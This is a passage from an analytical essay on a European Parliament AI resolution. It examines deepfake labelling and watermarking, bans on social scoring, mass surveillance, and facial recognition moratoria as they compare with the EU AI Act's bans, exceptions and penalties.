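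The report leaves out the most common use of deepfakes, pornography, which accounts for about 98 per cent of them according to a Commission figure in the European Parliament's 2025 briefing *Children and deepfakes*. Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes* attributes the same percentage to a Security Hero study of online videos, so the figure may rest on one company's count and is little help in judging how common cloned voices are. Even if the figure is too high, a label is the wrong remedy for pornographic deepfakes, because a fake sexual video humiliates its victim whether or not viewers know it is fake. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to ban "nudifier" apps, and companies had until 2 December to comply. Parliament's negotiating position exempted tools with effective safeguards against such use, according to eWeek's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Ban Non-Consensual AI Deepfakes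 in Landslide Decision*.

For other deepfakes, Parliament wanted creators to state that the video is not the original. That wording suits a doctored recording better than a video generated entirely by AI, which has no original. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, avoids this problem by requiring disclosure that AI generated or manipulated the content, and it expressly covers images and audio. The duty does not apply to uses that the law authorises for fighting crime, and the makers of plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works can disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. The Act is narrower than § 76 in that its labelling duty does not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so a pupil who makes a fake video of a teacher for fun need not label it.

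The Act goes further than Parliament had asked by also requiring companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. The 2026 deal gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. A voluntary code of practice supplies the technical detail. Under its drafts, from December 2025 and March 2026, providers would combine information attached to the file with an invisible watermark in the content, since neither is reliable alone. The drafts also propose a common icon for the visible label.

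An obvious objection to a labelling duty is that malicious makers of deepfakes will ignore it. Michal Šimečka, a Slovak liberal who voted for the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion in 2020, was later the target of a well-known deepfake. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated in which he seemed to discuss rigging the vote. A duty to label would hardly have deterred whoever made it. His party came second, and nobody knows whether the recording made a difference.

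The duty still has some value against such people. It makes omitting the label an offence, so an authority need not prove that the recording did harm. Machine-readable marks help too, because the company adds them without the user's cooperation and a platform can then label the content. But a determined forger can remove the marks or run an open model that does not add them. Widespread labelling may help the forger if people come to assume that anything without a label is real.

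Labels also have limited effect even when they appear. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The three experiments involved fewer than 700 people and did not measure votes, but they suggest that a voter can know a video is fake and still think worse of the candidate it shows.

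If so, Parliament's call for strict limits on deepfakes in elections matters more than the label. Parliament did not specify those limits, and EU law has not set them. The EU's rules on political advertising require advertisers to identify their adverts and who paid for them, but do not ban deepfakes. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and mentions marking deepfakes as one way to do so. A ban on realistic fakes of candidates in the last weeks of a campaign would be clearer, but it would need an exception for satire, and someone would have to decide quickly what qualifies.

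Finally, Parliament wants research to ensure that countermeasures keep up with malicious uses. Better detection can backfire, because forgers can use a detector to train their software until the detector no longer catches the result. STOA's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a study for Parliament's science and technology panel, lists automatic forgery detection among the developments that made the breakthrough in image manipulation possible. The alternative is to authenticate genuine recordings, with cameras that attach a secure record of where and when they took a picture. That would help a broadcaster or a court confirm that a video is real, but the lack of such a record would not show that a video is fake.

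## Mass surveillance, social scoring and facial recognition

In the rest of the civil chapter, Parliament takes its firmest position on social scoring. In § 72 it calls for an explicit ban on public authorities using mass social scoring to restrict citizens' rights. In the same paragraph it describes mass surveillance as a threat to fundamental rights, but asks only for scrutiny under international law. In § 56 it invites the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium on facial recognition (a suspension of use until certain conditions are met) and, depending on the result, to consider one.

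These positions are hard to reconcile, because a government has to watch people before it can score them. The explanation is probably political. No EU government was openly proposing a general score for its citizens, so none of them had to give anything up under a ban, whereas police forces and intelligence services already used surveillance and wanted to keep it.

### Mass surveillance

In § 72, Parliament is concerned that AI allows surveillance on an unprecedented scale, which threatens fundamental rights, and that it opens the way to unlawful interference in the sovereignty of states. The second concern explains why Parliament turns to international law. If a foreign agency monitors French phone calls, it is hard to establish which court has jurisdiction and who would enforce its judgment, both problems that Parliament mentions.

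The paragraph gives little protection to people whose own government monitors them, and EU law already went further. In October 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that states cannot make phone companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. It allowed such blanket retention only for a limited period, when a state faces a serious threat to national security.

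Some members wanted an outright ban on AI for mass surveillance. Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, asked the Legal Affairs Committee for one in a separate file on AI ethics, according to Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The European Parliament's results list does not give the wording of the failed plenary amendment to § 72 and attributes it only to "MEPs", so its failure is not evidence that Parliament rejected such a ban. The AI Act does not ban mass surveillance as such, and it exempts systems that states use exclusively for national security.

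### Social scoring

The ban in § 72 applies when a public authority scores people on a large scale and uses the scores to restrict citizens' rights. Most people associate social scoring with China, and European Business Review's *AI Act* (2023) describes it as "a pervasive population control system employed in parts of China". If the ban covered only that kind of system, it would prohibit something that no European government did.

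Human rights campaigners want a ban on social scoring to cover systems that European governments use. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) lists among these systems programs that flag people for fraud investigations and an Austrian algorithm that affects jobseekers' access to support. These systems link files about large groups of people, and Human Rights Watch argues that procedural safeguards cannot remedy the harm. On this view, telling a benefit claimant about her fraud score and letting her contest it would not be enough.

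It is unclear whether § 72 would cover that score. A benefits office that rates every claimant is scoring on a large scale, and stopping a payment may well restrict the right to social security. But the ban depends on what the authority uses the scores for, and the office would reply that it uses the program to find fraud. Human Rights Watch's position also seems too broad. A program that compares a claimant's declared income with her tax return is much easier to defend than one that takes account of her neighbourhood or divorce, and without any program, officials would have to rely on random checks or their own suspicions.

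The AI Act distinguishes between such programs by their data and consequences. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A worthy purpose therefore does not exempt a system from the ban. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from such things as a claimant's social media activity or the nationality of her spouse, a practice it regards as banned.

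The Act also covers private companies, which Parliament's § 72 and the Commission's proposal had both left out of the ban. Parliament's negotiators added them in early 2023. Genicot, in *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*, considers this the only major change to the proposed ban. Both differences from § 72 help the claimant, though she would still have to persuade a court or regulator that her treatment was disproportionate.

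### What a moratorium would cover

In § 56 Parliament describes two possible suspensions of facial recognition. One would cover its use by public authorities in public spaces and in premises for education and health care. The other would cover its use by law enforcement in "semi-public" spaces such as airports.

The moratorium would most clearly cover a police camera that looks for wanted people in a town square. It would also cover a camera at a school entrance, but only if a public authority uses it, because the European Parliament's French text applies that condition to schools and hospitals as well as streets. In France, Lebreton's own country, a Marseille court annulled a regional council's decision to test facial recognition gates at two secondary schools in February 2020, partly because the pupils could not consent freely.

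At an airport, the moratorium would cover border police but not an airline that checks faces at boarding. It also does not distinguish between picking a face out of a crowd and comparing a traveller's face with her passport photograph. Read literally, it would close the automated passport gates at many European airports, which members probably did not intend.

§ 56 does not cover private shops. Parliament would have left their use of facial recognition to data protection law, which turned out to be fairly effective. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona scanned customers' faces in 2020 to find people whom courts had banned from its shops, and in 2021 the data protection authority fined it about €2.5 million.

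It is odd that § 56 covers the police, since the report's full title limits it to state authority "outside the scope of criminal justice". The police also guard borders and keep public order, so § 56 can be read as consistent with the title, but finding suspects is a main reason they want the technology. The title presumably excludes criminal justice because the Civil Liberties Committee was preparing a separate report on it.

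In § 60 Parliament warns about the automated recognition of faces, movements and attitudes, and about the effects on privacy, data protection and discrimination. But the moratorium in § 56 covers only facial recognition, so police could still identify people by the way they walk.

Under § 56 the suspension would last until three conditions are met:

- Technical standards fully respect fundamental rights.
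- The results are neither biased nor discriminatory.
- Strict safeguards prevent abuse and ensure that any use is necessary and proportionate.

Parliament does not specify who decides when this has happened. Engineers can measure bias, at least roughly, but no technical standard can settle the political and legal question of whether scanning a whole crowd for one burglar is proportionate.

### From a ban to an assessment

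The paragraph was originally much stronger. Parltrack's *8 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2013(INI)* (2020) shows that Tang, a Dutch Social Democrat, wanted the Commission to consider "an absolute ban" on facial recognition in public spaces, schools and care premises, and a moratorium for police in semi-public spaces. He proposed this in amendment 57 to the Civil Liberties Committee's draft opinion. Eight days earlier, in the file on criminal matters, he had asked for a "permanent prohibition" in the same places (Parltrack, 2020).

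The committee replaced the ban with a moratorium, to be preceded by an assessment. It also narrowed the range of users covered, whereas Tang's ban would have stopped even a private security company from scanning faces in a public square. One of Tang's conditions for lifting the police moratorium was public trust in the necessity and proportionality of the technology. The committee required strict safeguards instead, an easier condition to meet because a government can write safeguards without persuading the public to believe in them.

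The Commission had recently abandoned the idea that Parliament was inviting it to assess. ID Tech Wire's *EU once again considers facial recognition ban* reports that the Commission raised a temporary ban in an early draft of its white paper on AI but dropped it from the final version in February 2020.

The two plenary votes on § 56 show that many members wanted the paragraph to go further. Members voted 345 to 323, with 25 abstentions, to keep the words about assessing a moratorium's consequences. Without those words, Parliament would have invited the Commission to consider a moratorium straight away. The rest of the paragraph passed by 556 to 103, with 34 abstentions. If the same 693 members took part in both votes, at least 186 supported the rest of the paragraph but opposed the words about assessment.

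Even their version would only have asked the Commission to "consider" a moratorium. But the American campaign group EPIC reported in *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021) that Parliament was "proposing a moratorium". The trade publication Biometric Update was closer to the text in *New European Parliament guidelines for AI and facial recognition invite moratorium consideration*.

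### Whether accuracy is enough

The condition about bias implies that a better system could be acceptable. Errors were a serious problem when members drafted § 56. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Even a low error rate matters when a camera scans a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station, 20 of them are wanted, and the system wrongly flags one face in a thousand. The police will get about 100 false alerts and at most 20 correct ones.

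Facial recognition has since improved a great deal. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from its live use in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts among more than three million scanned faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is troubling, although ten cases are too few to establish how biased the system is. Mistakes alone are now a much weaker reason to oppose the technology than they were in 2020.

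Many opponents have a different objection, that the police should not identify everyone in a public place to find a few people. This objection gets stronger as the technology improves, since an accurate system can identify everyone at a demonstration. The Commission accepted much of this reasoning in recital 18 of its AI Act proposal, which Parltrack (2022) reproduces. The Commission described real-time identification by police as particularly intrusive because it may affect much of the population and "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance".

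The case for the technology is that the police already search crowds for wanted people and do it badly. A camera may find an abducted child or an armed suspect within minutes. Several members wanted the Civil Liberties Committee to stress such benefits. One amendment on Parltrack concerns AI's potential against money laundering and terrorism, and another concerns its use in managing borders. Parliament recognises in § 66 that AI offers wide possibilities for fighting crime. That paragraph resembles another of Tang's amendments, but his also warned of risks to civil liberties.

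Supporters add that a well-designed system deletes the faces of people who are not on the list almost at once, so most passers-by lose very little. This is a good answer to the fear that the police will build a record of everyone's movements. It is less convincing as an answer to the fear of a later government, which could put protesters on the list without installing new cameras. ActuIA, a French AI magazine, similarly points out that cameras and microphones remain in place even when the authorities switch them off.

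The final condition in § 56 allows the objection in principle, because a court could find that scanning a whole crowd is disproportionate however accurate the system is. But Parliament did not take that position itself in January 2021.

### The October 2021 resolution

Parliament did take that position nine months later, on 6 October 2021, when it adopted the resolution on AI in criminal matters by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The rapporteur was Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist. Members argued that the authorities should monitor only citizens suspected of a crime, according to Engadget's *European Parliament calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces*. They also cited evidence that identification systems make more mistakes with some minorities.

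The central demand was a ban on any processing of biometric data for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", as quoted in Patrick Breyer's *European Parliament‘s Home Affairs Committee calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance*. The Civil Liberties Committee had approved it in June by 36 votes to 24, and wanted the Commission to enforce it, if necessary through infringement proceedings against member states. The committee also acknowledged the security case for AI. A recital in the European Parliament's *AI in criminal matters* (2021) lists financial crime, terrorist financing and the sexual abuse of children online among the areas where AI may help, then calls any blanket use for mass surveillance disproportionate.

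The resolution kept the idea of a moratorium. Digital Watch's *European Parliament calls for ban on automated recognition in public spaces* reports that members wanted one on police systems that identify people by their faces, except to identify victims of crime. The moratorium's conditions repeat those in § 56 almost word for word and add a requirement for empirical evidence of necessity and proportionality. The police could resume some uses, such as comparing a suspect's photograph with a database, once the technology and the law were good enough, but mass surveillance of public places would stay banned.

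Parliament also went further on other points. It opposed automated recognition at borders, according to EACCNY's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, which republishes Parliament's press release. It wanted to ban private databases of faces such as that of Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from the internet. According to ActuIA, its ban on social scoring covered systems that try to assess people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality.

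Members of the European People's Party tried to remove the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but the plenary rejected their amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. Computer Weekly reports that civil society groups had warned the amendments would also permit discriminatory predictive policing. ActuIA notes that Liberals, Social Democrats, Greens and the Left supported the resolution, while the far right split. Lebreton's group membership therefore does not show how he voted.

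### The AI Act's ban and its exceptions

By then the Commission had proposed its own ban, with exceptions. Campaigners wanted Parliament to delete the exceptions, include private users, and cover the later analysis of recordings as well as live identification (EDRi, *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban*). During the committee work on the Act, Lebreton, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gunnar Beck proposed an amendment to recital 1, on the law's purpose (European Parliament, 2022). In June 2023 Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions on live identification in public places, but the member states' governments got the exceptions back in the final negotiations.

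Article 5 therefore bans the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces except for three purposes:

- They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- They may prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack.
- They may look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

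A member state must first pass a law that allows such use, and it can set stricter rules than the Act or allow none at all. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

The AI Act's rules for a camera in a public square are stricter than § 56, which would only have led the Commission to consider a suspension. The same rules apply in an airport's departure hall but not at border control, which the Act does not treat as publicly accessible. Comparing a traveller's face with her passport photo does not count as remote identification. The ban does not cover a school that uses facial recognition to admit pupils or a shop that scans its customers, so data protection law is still the main limit on both. But Article 5 bans most emotion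 recognition in schools and workplaces, as well as the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build databases.

The ban's largest weakness is that it covers only "real-time" identification. Police who record a public square and identify people the next day fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead. Those rules require a link to a crime and, in most cases, approval from a court or another authority, but they do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the EU's existing law on police data allows such searches only if strictly necessary.

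This distinction mattered in Hungary soon after the ban took effect. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities prohibit Pride marches and the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march was a minor offence, far below the Act's threshold of four years in prison. Whether the system was legal therefore depended largely on whether comparing photographs from a march with a database counts as real-time identification. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay is significant once the person is likely to have left the place. On that view, Article 5 prohibits identifying marchers during the march but not necessarily that evening, although both would have much the same effect on someone deciding whether to attend.

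The Act's penalties are also weaker against the state than against companies. Since August 2025 a company that breaks the bans has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its authorities can be fined, so a government can exempt its own police from fines for unlawful facial recognition.
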